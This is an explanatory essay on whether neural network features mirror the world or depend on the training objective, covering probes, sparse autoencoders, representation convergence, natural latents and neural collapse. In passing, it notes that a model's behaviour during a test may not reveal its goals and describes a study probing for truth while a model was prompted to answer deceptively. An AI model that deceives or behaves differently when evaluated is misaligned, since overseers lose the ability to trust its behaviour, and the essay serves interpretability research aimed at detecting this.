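# Task-relative and task-independent representations in neural networks, and what each implies for interpretability

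## What it means for a feature to depend on the task

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the numbers in the layer before. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them until the network's outputs score well on some measure. What the activations in the middle layers represent is a by-product of this process. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what they represent and how they produce the network's behaviour.

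A network's features might reflect the structure of the world that produced its data, in which case any competent network would learn much the same ones. They might instead depend on the task, so that a network trained to name birds would learn different features from one trained to fill in missing patches of the same photographs. Which is true affects whether researchers can trust an interpretability tool built on one model when they use it on another. This matters because the tools take effort to build and are often built on a single model. It also affects whether people who work on AI safety can read a model's goals from its internals, which they would like to do because its behaviour during a test may not show them.

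### Representations, features and tools

A *representation* is the vector of activations that a network computes for an input at a given layer. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a function that assigns a vector of n numbers to every input. Each input is then a point in n-dimensional space, so we can see which inputs lie close together, or which way the point moves when the input changes.

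A *feature* is a property of the input that the representation encodes, often as a direction in the representation space. The further a point lies along that direction, the more strongly the input has the property. Usage varies, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions and circuit components among the things researchers have called features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, also requires that a feature affect the model's behaviour. The looser sense works better here, because whether the model uses a property is one of the things to find out, and a definition that required use would settle it beforehand.

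The *training objective* is the quantity that training optimises, such as accuracy at sorting images, success at predicting the next word of a text, or a reward.

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. The researcher runs labelled inputs through the model, records the activations h, and fits weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b predicts the label. High accuracy on new inputs shows that the activations contain the information, although Barez and colleagues advise comparing the probe with one fitted to random labels, because a flexible probe can memorise.

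A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions without using labels. The directions are the columns of a matrix D, and the SAE approximates each activation vector h as Dz, where most entries of z are zero. Training minimises ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many directions at once. Each entry in the dictionary is called a *latent*, and researchers usually describe it in a few words after looking at the inputs that activate it.

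To use a *steering vector* v, a researcher replaces the activations h with h + αv as the model runs, where α sets the strength, and checks whether the output changes. A common way to compute v is to average the activations on prompts that the model refuses and subtract the average on prompts that it answers.

### An invented example

Suppose that a set of images varies in shape (circle or square), colour (red or blue) and texture (striped or plain), with every combination equally common. A network learns to report the shape. Let s be +1 for a circle and −1 for a square, let c be +1 for red and −1 for blue, and let t be +1 for striped and −1 for plain. The network's last hidden layer has three activations:

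h = (s, 2c, 0.1t) + noise,

where the noise on each activation has a standard deviation of 0.2. The final step looks only at the first activation and answers "circle" if it is positive. All of these numbers are invented, and in a real network the directions would rarely line up with single activations. They give the following results.

| Property | Accuracy of a linear probe | Share of the activations' variance | Accuracy at reporting shape once the property's direction is deleted |
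|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 100% | 19% | 50% |
| Colour | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| Texture | 69% | 0.2% | 100% |

(Noise makes up the rest of the variance.) The first column shows whether a property is *decodable*, meaning that an outside observer can recover it. The second shows how *prominent* it is, meaning how much of the variation between activation vectors it accounts for. The last shows whether it is *used*, meaning that the network's output depends on it. Colour is perfectly decodable and by far the most prominent property, but the network does not use it.

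Distances mislead in the same way. Without noise, a red circle lies 4 units from the matching blue circle and only 2 from the matching red square, which would suggest that the network sorts by colour. Intervening on the activations shows that it sorts by shape. Subtracting 1 from the first activation makes the network equally likely to call a circle "circle" or "square", and subtracting 2 reliably changes its answer to "square". No shift along the colour direction changes the answer.

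The example exaggerates an effect that real networks also show. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks to classify images by shape, colour or texture and found that training partly suppressed the other two properties but left them decodable above chance.

### How the three come apart in real networks

Research on language provided early evidence that a property can be decoded from a network that doesn't need it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from the simplest network with 82% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and did no better on a network trained on the same amount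 of ordinary data.

However, most of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. When the researchers started from random word vectors instead, the simplest network's score for tense fell from 84% to 60%. Much of the information that seemed to serve no purpose was therefore left over from a previous training objective. The 60% score was still above chance, so the earlier training doesn't explain all of the information.

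The gap between decoding and use persists in recent language models. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using prompts that told the model to answer deceptively. They split the activations into SAE latents and ranked these by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction, then by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to it. The top latents in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Deleting latents that ranked high on both flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting latents that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. The contrast was weaker on statements not used for the ranking, at 12% against 8.5%, so the earlier figures somewhat overstate it, but the order of the groups held across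 five repetitions.

Whole models can also differ in this respect. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) describes linear maps that recover a word's parent category from the activations of all four models studied. In one of them, Qwen3 14B, the directions involved often only weakly affected the words the model then predicted.

Barez and colleagues point out that a deletion test can leave behaviour unchanged even when the network uses the deleted property, because the network may hold a second copy of it. If the invented network also stored shape in a fourth activation, and the final step added the two copies, deleting the first would leave every answer correct. Deletion can also miss part of a property or damage a neighbouring one.

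Many methods depend on how prominent a feature is, that is, how much of the variance in activations it explains. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that outputs two properties equally well, though one accounts for over 50% of the variance in its last hidden layer and the other for about 5%. An SAE is scored on how well it reconstructs activations, so it may favour high-variance features and neglect others that matter to the computation, as *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) warns.

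How much the training loss depends on a property can also change during training while the property stays equally decodable. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) followed 12 linguistic concepts through the training of two small language models. At each of 19 checkpoints, they fitted a probe for the concept and measured what share of the next-word loss's sensitivity to the activations lay in the probe's directions, relative to chance and to a control task. The first peak in this measure came before the steepest rise in decodability for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. For parts of speech, the measure then declined although the probe stayed accurate, a change that probing only the finished model would not reveal.

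Philosophers have a related dispute about when an internal state represents anything. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that correlation is not enough to decide this. A state that responds to dogs may also respond to a horse in bad light, so deciding which one it represents requires looking at its role in the rest of the system. Lampinen and colleagues accordingly require that a state affect behaviour as well as be decodable. *Representation in large language models* (2025) requires that a state carry information the system could exploit. Colour in the invented network fails the stricter test and arguably passes the looser one, since further training could connect the existing colour direction to the output. An unused feature may therefore still matter to anyone who plans to train the model further.

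### A scale with two ends

A representation is *task-independent* if its features follow the structure of the data's source, so that training would produce them under many objectives. It is *task-relative* if its features, or their prominence, depend on the training objective. These are the ends of a scale, and different features of the same network can fall at different points on it. For example, a network might keep colour decodable whatever its task, but make colour more prominent when the task requires it.

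In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) described much the same contrast as a choice for designers, who can aim for features that stay constant when anything irrelevant to the task varies, or for features that separate as many of the data's underlying factors as possible. Bengio and his coauthors preferred the second aim because it is hard to know in advance which factors will matter, and one set of features may have to serve several tasks.

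Task-relative and task-independent features are easy to tell apart when the objective is narrow. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose planning depends on the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles but not their colour. If a planner's activations encode colour in detail, the planning objective is unlikely to be the reason.

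Nearly any property of the world that people write about helps a language model predict the next word in some passage. Even the colour of a car helps if a witness statement mentions it. The features that serve the objective are therefore largely the same as the features that mirror the world, so finding geography or grammar inside a language model is not evidence that its features are task-relative or that they are task-independent. A broad objective can still affect how prominent a feature is, because it rewards a property according to how often, and how much, that property helps.

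Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, shows the blurring under controlled conditions. He trained models on seven geometric tasks, such as giving the distance between two cities, using 5,075 real cities identified only by code numbers. Models trained on single tasks arranged the same cities very differently. Training on distance produced thread-like structures, while training on angle produced a two-dimensional sheet. Models trained on two or three tasks each were much more alike, even when they had no task in common, and reached about 0.85 on CKA, a similarity score whose maximum is 1. These results come from one small world and one type of network. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026), also at very small scale, tests transformers, the design behind current language models. It finds that probes for mathematical properties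 outside the training tasks generally work better when training has covered more tasks.

One could say that Park's multi-task models learned the map, or that they learned what several map-reading tasks require. His experiment gives no reason to prefer either. Huh and colleagues take the first view much further and propose that networks in general are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Landau and Keren doubt that one can coherently assess what a representation is about apart from any task. If they are right, the task-independent end of the scale is an idealisation.

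### The trade-off to test

A second network could have the same hidden layer as the invented one, (s, 2c, 0.1t), but a final step that outputs colour from the second activation. Because the hidden layers are identical, any probe or SAE built on the first network would work on the second, and you couldn't tell from the hidden layer which network performs which task. If each network instead kept only the feature it outputs, the first would have (s, 0, 0) and the second (0, 2c, 0). You could then tell each network's task from the variance of its activations, and a colour probe trained on the second would be useless on the first.

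If features reflect the structure of the world, interpretability tools should transfer between models, but we should learn little about a model's goals from its features. If features depend on the training objective instead, we should be able to infer the objective from them, but tools should transfer poorly. So across many pairs of models, the better a probe trained on one model works on the other, the harder it should be to tell from their activations what each was trained to do.

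The claim about transfer is widely supported as a conditional. Barez and colleagues expect methods to transfer more readily between independently trained models if those models learn the same representations, and less readily if they share only general patterns of computation. The claim about goals is more open to dispute. The online explainer *what is the natural abstractions hypothesis* argues that if advanced AI systems reliably used approximately human concepts, there would be no fundamental barrier to interpreting them, and it might also become possible to edit their goals. Shared concepts would give people a vocabulary for describing a model's goals, but people would still have to determine which of those concepts the model pursues.

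The first pair of networks also suggests how the trade-off could fail. A colour probe works unchanged on both networks, but a colour steering vector does not carry over. A large enough push along the second activation reverses the colour network's answers but does not change the shape network's. The networks share these features and differ only in what the final step does with them. A researcher who tested how each network uses its features, as well as what the features encode, could tell the networks apart and still use the same probe on both.

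## Reasons to expect features that mirror the world

Several theoretical arguments predict that networks will learn much the same features whatever their training objective, provided the objective is demanding enough. One starts from the statistics of the data, and others from the number of tasks, the conditions under which two observers must share a concept, or the knowledge an agent needs to reach many goals. Each relies on assumptions that real networks satisfy only in part, so we should expect exceptions where those assumptions fail.

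### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues propose that networks trained with different objectives, data and kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They named the idea after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In their analogy, images and sentences are shadows of the reality that generates them. The hypothesis grew out of measurements on vision and language models, though *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) disputes some of those measurements. Huh and colleagues suggest three pressures that could drive the convergence.

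The first reason is that adding tasks can shrink the set of representations that work but cannot enlarge it. A representation that supports ten tasks also supports any five of them, but the reverse need not hold. Next-word prediction is in effect a great many tasks at once. However, the set need not shrink to a single representation, because if one representation supports every task, so does any scrambled version that later layers can unscramble.

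The second pressure is model capacity. If there is a best representation, small models may be unable to compute it and may learn different approximations, while large models can all come close to it. This assumes that different training objectives have similar optima, which is a large part of the dispute. If two objectives have different optima, then by the same reasoning, models trained on them should become less alike as they get larger.

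The third reason is a bias towards simplicity. Training tends to find simple fits to the data, partly because designers penalise large weights and partly because of how training works. Huh and colleagues suggest that this bias is stronger in bigger models. The bias could rule out the scrambled versions. But the simplest representation for a narrow task may discard everything the task doesn't need, such as colour when a network only has to report shape. Simplicity therefore favours features that mirror the world only when the tasks are broad enough to require them.

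Huh and colleagues accept this limit, writing that their argument holds only for systems optimised to do well at many tasks. A system that predicts protein structures and a car that follows lanes might have little in common, and a special-purpose system may do better with shortcuts that have little to do with reality. They also point out that researchers often try to imitate human abilities and favour designs that suit the available hardware. Either habit could make models alike for reasons unrelated to the structure of the world.

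### From co-occurrence to a shared geometry

The three pressures suggest that networks will converge, but not which representation they will converge on. Huh and colleagues derive one candidate by assuming an idealised world that consists of a sequence of discrete events. A sensor turns each event into an observation, such as an image or a word. Let P(a) be the probability of event a, and let P(a, b) be the probability that a and b occur within a short time of each other.

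The network in the derivation is a *contrastive learner*, which learns by telling positive pairs of observations, which occurred close together in time, from negative pairs, which come from unrelated times. The network computes a vector f(a) for each observation a and uses the inner product f(a)·f(b) to score how likely a pair is to be positive. The derivation has four steps.

1. The training loss is lowest when the score equals the log odds that the pair is positive.
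2. If a share p of the training pairs are positive, Bayes' rule gives those log odds as log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + log[p / (1 − p)].
3. The first term is the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) of a and b, which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. The second term is the same for every pair. At the optimum, therefore, f(a)·f(b) = PMI(a, b) + a constant.
4. Suppose that every sensor is one-to-one, so that an event always produces the same observation and no two events produce the same one. Two images then occur together exactly as often as the two events behind them, and so do the two matching words. Every sensor gives the same PMI values.

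The distance between two vectors depends only on inner products, and the constant cancels out when the distance is calculated. A vision model and a language model would therefore arrange the events in the same shape, although one might be rotated or shifted relative to the other. After correcting for the rotation and shift, a researcher could use any linear probe trained on one model on the other.

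As an invented example, take a world with four equally common events: a flying bat, a cave, a baseball bat and a ball. Out of every 64 positive pairs, the combinations occur this often:

| | Flying bat | Cave | Baseball bat | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying bat | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Cave | 6 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Baseball bat | 1 | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Ball | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 |

Chance alone would put 4 pairs in every cell. The PMI of an event with itself is therefore log₂(8/4) = 1. The flying bat and the cave have a PMI of log₂(6/4) ≈ 0.58, as do the baseball bat and the ball. Every other pair of events has a PMI of log₂(1/4) = −2.

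A network can match these values with three activations:

- flying bat: (1.18, 0.46, 0)
- cave: (1.18, −0.46, 0)
- baseball bat: (−1.18, 0, 0.46)
- ball: (−1.18, 0, −0.46)

The inner product of the first two vectors is 1.39 − 0.21 = 1.18, which is their PMI of 0.58 plus a constant of 0.60. For every other pair, the inner product also equals the PMI plus 0.60, apart from rounding. The first activation separates the wildlife scene from the ball game, although no label in the training data mentioned either. The calculation would be the same if the sensor were a one-to-one vocabulary instead of a camera.

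English, however, uses the same word for both kinds of bat. A model trained on text would see these counts instead:

| | "bat" | "cave" | "ball" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bat" | 18 | 7 | 7 |
| "cave" | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| "ball" | 7 | 1 | 8 |

"Bat" now accounts for half of all observations, so chance would pair it with "cave" 8 times in 64. The two occur together 7 times, which gives them a PMI of log(7/8) = −0.19, and "bat" and "ball" have the same PMI. In the vision model, the flying bat has a PMI of 0.58 with the cave and −2 with the ball. The language model places "bat" equally far from both, so no rotation or added constant can make the two arrangements match, even though each model fits its own data perfectly. The mismatch doesn't extend to the relation between "cave" and "ball", which still have a PMI of −2.

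Real language models read whole passages, and the surrounding words usually show which bat the writer meant. Other differences between what words and pictures convey are harder to overcome. Huh and colleagues note that words may not capture the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and that a belief in freedom of speech is hard to convey in a picture. They acknowledge that the proof strictly holds only for one-to-one sensors. For other cases, they suggest the weaker claim that two models can become similar only up to a limit set by the models' capacity and by how much information their inputs share.

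They left open whether this cap matters in practice. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that it does. More detailed captions made language models' representations more like those of vision models, but the gain levelled off before the similarity reached that between two models of the same modality.

### How the training objective enters the derivation

The derivation also assumes that a network can produce inner products that match the PMI values. Huh and colleagues prove that an exact match is possible if no two different events occur together more often than chance and the PMI values for pairs of different events all lie within a narrow band, which gets narrower as the number of events grows. They call this condition "somewhat strict". It isn't necessary, since the bat and the cave break it and three activations were still enough to match their world exactly. Huh and colleagues also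 argue that convergence doesn't need an exact match.

The choice of positive pairs matters more, because it is part of the training objective. In the derivation, positive pairs are events that occur close together in the world. Researchers who train vision models often instead pair two altered copies of one photograph, such as two crops.

A JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) learns from positive pairs, each made up of two views of the same thing, by predicting the representation of one view from the other. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that separately trained models learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if their positive pairs relate the same states of the world, for example by pairing two observations of one scene. If the pairs are corrupted copies of a single observation, the model instead learns a representation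 specific to its own kind of input.

*Platonic Reasoning* (2026) points out that for most kinds of input, nobody knows which pairs would satisfy the theorem. The derivation is the strongest mathematical case for task-independent features, but it applies only to objectives that already relate observations in the way the theorem requires.

### Whether the shared geometry is a picture of reality

*Reality and Practice* (2026) accepts the evidence of convergence and the mathematics but objects to the Platonic interpretation. Even if the assumptions hold and two models share a geometry, the mathematics concerns only relations. It compares representations by the similarities they assign to pairs of inputs, and the derivation ends with a table of how often things occur together. The derivation does not show that this table describes an ideal reality.

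The paper offers another reading, based on Wittgenstein's later philosophy, in which categories are useful compressions whose members are linked by overlapping resemblances. On this reading, representations of pictures and words match because people use both in dealing with the same physical world, and the shared geometry reflects those practices at one point in time, though they keep changing. Huh and colleagues allow for something similar, since they say an "event" may be only an index for observations, with no further physical meaning.

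Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, also accept that models share structure but deny that it reveals the fundamental nature of reality. In both English and Portuguese, the vector for "dragon" lies close to those for "serpent" and "monster", even though dragons don't exist. They trace most shared structure to the world as people experience it, since people write about things together when they encounter them together. They also consider whether some of it could come from the way human brains process information, from conditions on Earth, or from the algorithms that produce the vectors.

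Landau and Keren reach a similar conclusion from the philosophy of mind. They argue that the evidence is compatible with the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

The mathematics supports only the relational reading, which is the weaker claim. That reading is enough to justify moving interpretability tools between models, because a probe for dragons can transfer between two models that have both learned how people write about dragons. The two readings lead to different predictions for models trained on data that people did not write, draw or photograph, such as raw sensor data from a machine. On the Platonic reading, such a model's representations should eventually converge with those of other models if it is capable enough and its tasks are broad enough. The relational reading gives no reason to expect this unless the sensor data has co-occurrence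 patterns similar to those in the other models' data.

### Many tasks can fix the underlying variables

*Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) gives a more precise version of the argument from the number of tasks, one that does not depend on co-occurrence. In it, a system has to locate a hidden point x with D coordinates, which could stand for the size and ripeness of a fruit. The system receives a series of noisy readings of x, scrambled by a fixed transformation that loses no information. It then answers N yes-or-no questions, each about which side of a straight boundary x lies on, and must give the correct probability for each answer.

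Vafidis and colleagues prove that the internal state behind the answers must encode the best estimate of x that the readings allow. This holds if there are at least as many questions as coordinates, the boundaries face in enough different directions to cover all D dimensions, and there is some noise. With the usual S-shaped output function, a linear probe can read the estimate almost exactly. If the boundaries are random and the questions far outnumber the coordinates, each coordinate also gets its own direction, at right angles to the others.

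The proof converts probabilities into distances. Suppose a system estimates two coordinates, each with a standard error of 0.1, and is asked whether each one is positive. If it gives a probability of 84% that the first is positive, its estimate of that coordinate must be 0.1, one standard error above zero. A probability of 97.7% for the second means an estimate of 0.2, two standard errors above zero. The two answers together fix the estimate at (0.1, 0.2). Without noise, both probabilities would be 100% and would show only that both coordinates were positive.

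Trained networks behaved much as the theorem predicts. Vafidis and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process their input one step at a time, on tasks with two hidden coordinates. They fitted a linear probe on three quarters of the space and tested it on the remaining quarter, where it accounted for 96% of the variation, compared with 97% for a probe fitted on the whole space. In experiments with more coordinates, probes did badly when there were fewer tasks than coordinates.

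In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) had earlier found the same pattern in simulations with five underlying variables. They scrambled the variables into an input with close to 200 dimensions, then trained networks on random yes-or-no tasks that depended on the variables. A network trained on a single task collapsed its representation onto one dimension, corresponding to the answer. Networks trained on more than five tasks recovered the variables in a form that allowed generalisation. With eight tasks, a classifier trained on one half of the space was over 90% accurate on the other half.

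The weakest assumption in the theorem is that the tasks divide the world along straight boundaries in the underlying variables. Johnston and Fusi tested tasks that don't, by cutting the space into a grid and assigning each cell to one of two categories at random. Networks trained on many such tasks did not recover the five variables, because knowing a variable's value no longer helped across tasks. But networks trained on 15 of the original tasks together with more than 45 grid tasks still represented the variables well, so a minority of tasks with a common structure can apparently be enough for a network to learn them.

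The theorem is therefore less Platonic than it first appears, because its D coordinates are only those on which the tasks depend. In the invented world of shapes, colours and textures, a hundred tasks about shape and colour would not require a network to represent texture. Vafidis and colleagues accordingly suggest that convergence depends mainly on how diverse and comprehensive the tasks are. Two networks should share features if their tasks cover the same variables, even if they have no task in common. Consistent with this, Park's models of city locations became more alike when each was trained on several tasks.

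The estimate of x can be calculated from the answers alone, so any state that produces the answers must contain it. The theorem guarantees little about the earlier layers of a deep network, where researchers often place their probes. The system doesn't have to be perfect for the theorem to be useful. If its errors on different questions are independent and average out to zero, the error in the recovered estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N.

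### Concepts that different observers must share

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a version of the convergence idea that concerns concepts. His *natural abstraction hypothesis* holds that a wide variety of minds will settle on the same high-level summaries of their environment, because most of the detail in a system has no effect on anything far away. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but almost all that matters to the rest of the machine is its angle of rotation. Any mind that needs to predict the machine has a reason to track the angle and ignore the atoms.

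Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result that makes part of this exact. They imagine two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂. Each of them explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with hidden variables, but not necessarily the same ones. (Statisticians call hidden variables latents. These are not the latents in an SAE's dictionary.) Alice's variable is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

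- *Mediation:* once the variable is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- *Redundancy:* X₁ alone is enough to work out the variable, and so is X₂ alone.

In a gas that has settled to an even temperature, an observer can estimate the temperature very precisely from either of two well-separated regions, so the temperature is redundant. It also mediates between the regions, because once the temperature is known, the exact positions and speeds of the molecules in one region give almost no information about those in the other.

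The theorem is that Alice can be sure Bob's variables determine hers, whichever ones he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. A natural latent is sufficient because Bob's variables have to account for everything that connects X₁ and X₂. The temperature is part of that connection, because it can be worked out from either region alone, so Bob's variables must contain it, whether or not he has a name for it. A natural latent is also necessary because the rules allow Bob to use either X₁ or X₂ as his hidden variable. Alice's variable follows from his in both cases only if it can be worked out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone.

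The result also holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again. The two batches nearly always agree, and the redundancy condition fails by only 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority result, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss.

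A natural latent does not always exist, though. The heights of two siblings are correlated because of shared genes and upbringing, but neither height alone is enough to work them out, so no variable meets both conditions. How many human concepts meet both, even approximately, is an empirical question.

The observers must also agree in their predictions about X₁ and X₂, and on the boundary between them. Two language models trained on similar text come fairly close to meeting these conditions. A language model and a network that only names birds do not, because the bird network makes no predictions about most of what the language model predicts. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited internal bandwidth to represent natural latents in practice, but they offer this as an intuition, not a theorem.

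Even when the conditions hold, the theorem sets only a minimum on what two models share. Bob's variables must contain the temperature, but they may also contain any amount of detail that Alice's lack. The theorem also doesn't limit how complicated the function from his variables to hers may be, so a linear probe that reads temperature from one network could fail on another that encodes it nonlinearly.

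### What agents need to know to reach many goals

A similar argument applies to systems that act. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that receives a goal and chooses actions to reach it. The environment has a finite number of states, and each action has some probability P of leading from one state to another. A goal may consist of several subgoals in sequence, and n is the length of the longest sequence the agent can handle. The agent's failure rate δ is relative to the best possible agent, so an agent with δ = 0.1 succeeds at least 90% as often as the best one.

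Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can calculate an estimate P̂ of each of these probabilities, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method is to make the agent choose between two incompatible goals. Suppose we want to know how often pulling a lever opens a door. We could have the agent commit in advance to one of two outcomes: the door opens on more than 30 of the next 100 pulls, or it opens on 30 or fewer. We reward the agent only if the outcome it chose occurs, so a competent agent picks the more likely one. We then repeat the choice with other thresholds. The point where the agent switches gives a rough estimate of how likely a pull is to open the door.

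For P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the formula gives a maximum error of about 0.11 if the agent can handle 51 subgoals, and about 0.03 if it can handle 501. Relative to an event's probability, the guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.001, the bound for 51 subgoals is about 0.007, seven times the probability, so a competent agent may know almost nothing about such an event.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simpler version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

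The theorem does not apply to *myopic* agents, which pursue only the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect behaviour by such an agent puts no useful bounds on the transition probabilities, so the agent does not need to learn them. The original proof also assumes that the agent can observe the whole state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes both assumptions and extends the result to somewhat less general agents, although the model recovered from a randomised agent is less accurate.

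For interpretability, the method's main weakness is that it recovers the world model from the agent's choices, not from its activations. The agent's network must contain the information in some form, because it produces the choices. But the theorem does not show that any layer holds the information in a form that a probe could read, or that the agent uses it to plan. Two equally competent agents with the same recoverable world model could still represent it quite differently in their activations.

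The result also suggests that finding a world model will reveal little about an agent's goals. The recovered probabilities describe the environment, so they should be much the same for any agent competent enough to meet the theorem's conditions, whatever it would do if left to itself. The theorem applies only to agents that can pursue many goals on request, which excludes an agent with a single fixed goal. A single-goal agent can manage with a *value-equivalent* model, which is accurate only about what affects its reward, and the gaps in that model could be evidence of what the reward was.

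## Reasons to expect features that serve the training objective

Training scores a network only on its outputs, so a feature that never improves them takes up capacity with no benefit. We should therefore expect a network's features to reflect its objective, and to reflect the world only where the objective requires it. The arguments for this view are as exact as those for convergence, but most of them show what a network can discard without doing worse on its objective, not whether training makes the network discard it.

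### The least a network must keep

Let X be the input and Y what the network has to predict. A function f(X) is a *sufficient statistic* if, once you know f(X), the rest of X gives no further information about Y. It is *minimal* if you could also calculate it from any other sufficient statistic, so it contains only the information needed to predict Y. In the invented network that outputs shape, the hidden layer (s, 2c, 0.1t) is sufficient, and s alone is minimal.

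When the input leaves Y uncertain, a sufficient statistic has to preserve the probability of each value of Y. Suppose 90% of patients with a cough have flu, as do 90% of those with a fever and 40% of those with a rash. A network that predicts flu can represent cough and fever identically but must represent rash differently. In general, two inputs can share a representation if they give the same probabilities for Y. A different Y groups the inputs differently, so each task has its own minimal statistic.

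### Separating the loss from the target

A training objective combines a target, which is what the network has to predict, with a loss function, which scores the predictions. Xu and Zheng (2024), in *Dependence Induced Representations*, prove that the loss function has only a limited influence on the best features. They start from how far each pair of values departs from chance:

i(x, y) = P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y)) − 1.

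This is the ratio inside the PMI, minus one, so it is zero for pairs that occur together exactly as often as chance predicts. They then write it as a sum:

i(x, y) = σ₁f₁(x)g₁(y) + σ₂f₂(x)g₂(y) + …

Here f₁ and g₁ are the functions of x and y that correlate most strongly with each other, and σ₁ is their correlation. The next pair has the strongest correlation of any functions uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. The functions f₁, f₂, … form a minimal sufficient statistic. According to the theorem, the best features for a large family of losses have the form φ(f₁(x), f₂(x), …), where only φ depends on the loss. The family includes cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers and language models.

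The invented world of bats, caves and balls has three such functions. One separates the wildlife scene from the ball game, with a correlation of 0.75. The second separates the flying bat from the cave, and the third separates the baseball bat from the ball, each with a correlation of 0.125. The contrastive learner placed the flying bat at (1.18, 0.46, 0). A loss that fitted i(x, y) directly, without taking a logarithm, would place it at (0.87, 0.50, 0). Both losses use the same three functions but scale them by different amounts, so a linear probe built for one network would work on the other after rescaling.

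Changing the target has a much larger effect. If the network only has to classify an event as part of the wildlife scene or the ball game, the flying bat and the cave always get the same label. The sum then has a single term, and the best features no longer distinguish the bat from the cave. Xu and Zheng's result therefore gives reason to expect agreement between networks that learn the same labels with different losses, but not between a network that classifies birds and one that fills in missing patches.

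The theorem assumes that the variables take finitely many values, that the network can compute any function of its input, and that training reaches the optimum. Some losses have more than one optimum, and guaranteeing a solution of this form then requires a small penalty on large features. The proof does not account for architecture or the course of training, both of which affect real networks.

### Neural collapse

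Image classifiers can come close to the theoretical optimum. In a typical training set each image appears once, with one label, so the label is a function of the image and the minimal sufficient statistic is the label. Xu and Zheng show that the best features give all images with the same label the same representation.

Researchers had already seen this happen. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained networks of three common designs on seven image datasets, with equally many images in each class. They continued training after the networks classified almost every training image correctly, when the loss can still fall because the network can become more confident. Four things happened in the last layer before the output, and Papyan and his coauthors called them *neural collapse*:

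1. The activations for each class gathered at the class mean.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, approached equal lengths and equal angles.
3. The weights of the final classifier lined up with the class means.
4. The network's answer came to match the class with the nearest mean.

The angle follows from a short calculation. Take three classes whose means m₁, m₂ and m₃ each lie at distance 1 from the overall mean. Measured from there, the means add up to zero, so

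0 = ‖m₁ + m₂ + m₃‖² = 3 + 6 cos θ,

which gives cos θ = −1/2, an angle of 120°. The means could be at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and every pair is 1.73 apart. If the classes are cats, dogs and lorries, cats end up as far from dogs as from lorries. For C classes, the same calculation gives a cosine of −1/(C − 1).

Abrahao (2026) warns in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* that the average cosine between pairs of *n* centred vectors of equal length is always −1/(*n* − 1), whether or not a network has learned anything. For example, four vectors pointing north, east, south and west have an average cosine of −1/3, although some pairs are at right angles and others point in opposite directions. Papyan and his coauthors also measured how much the cosines varied between pairs, and this variation shrank towards zero, so their finding does not depend on the average.

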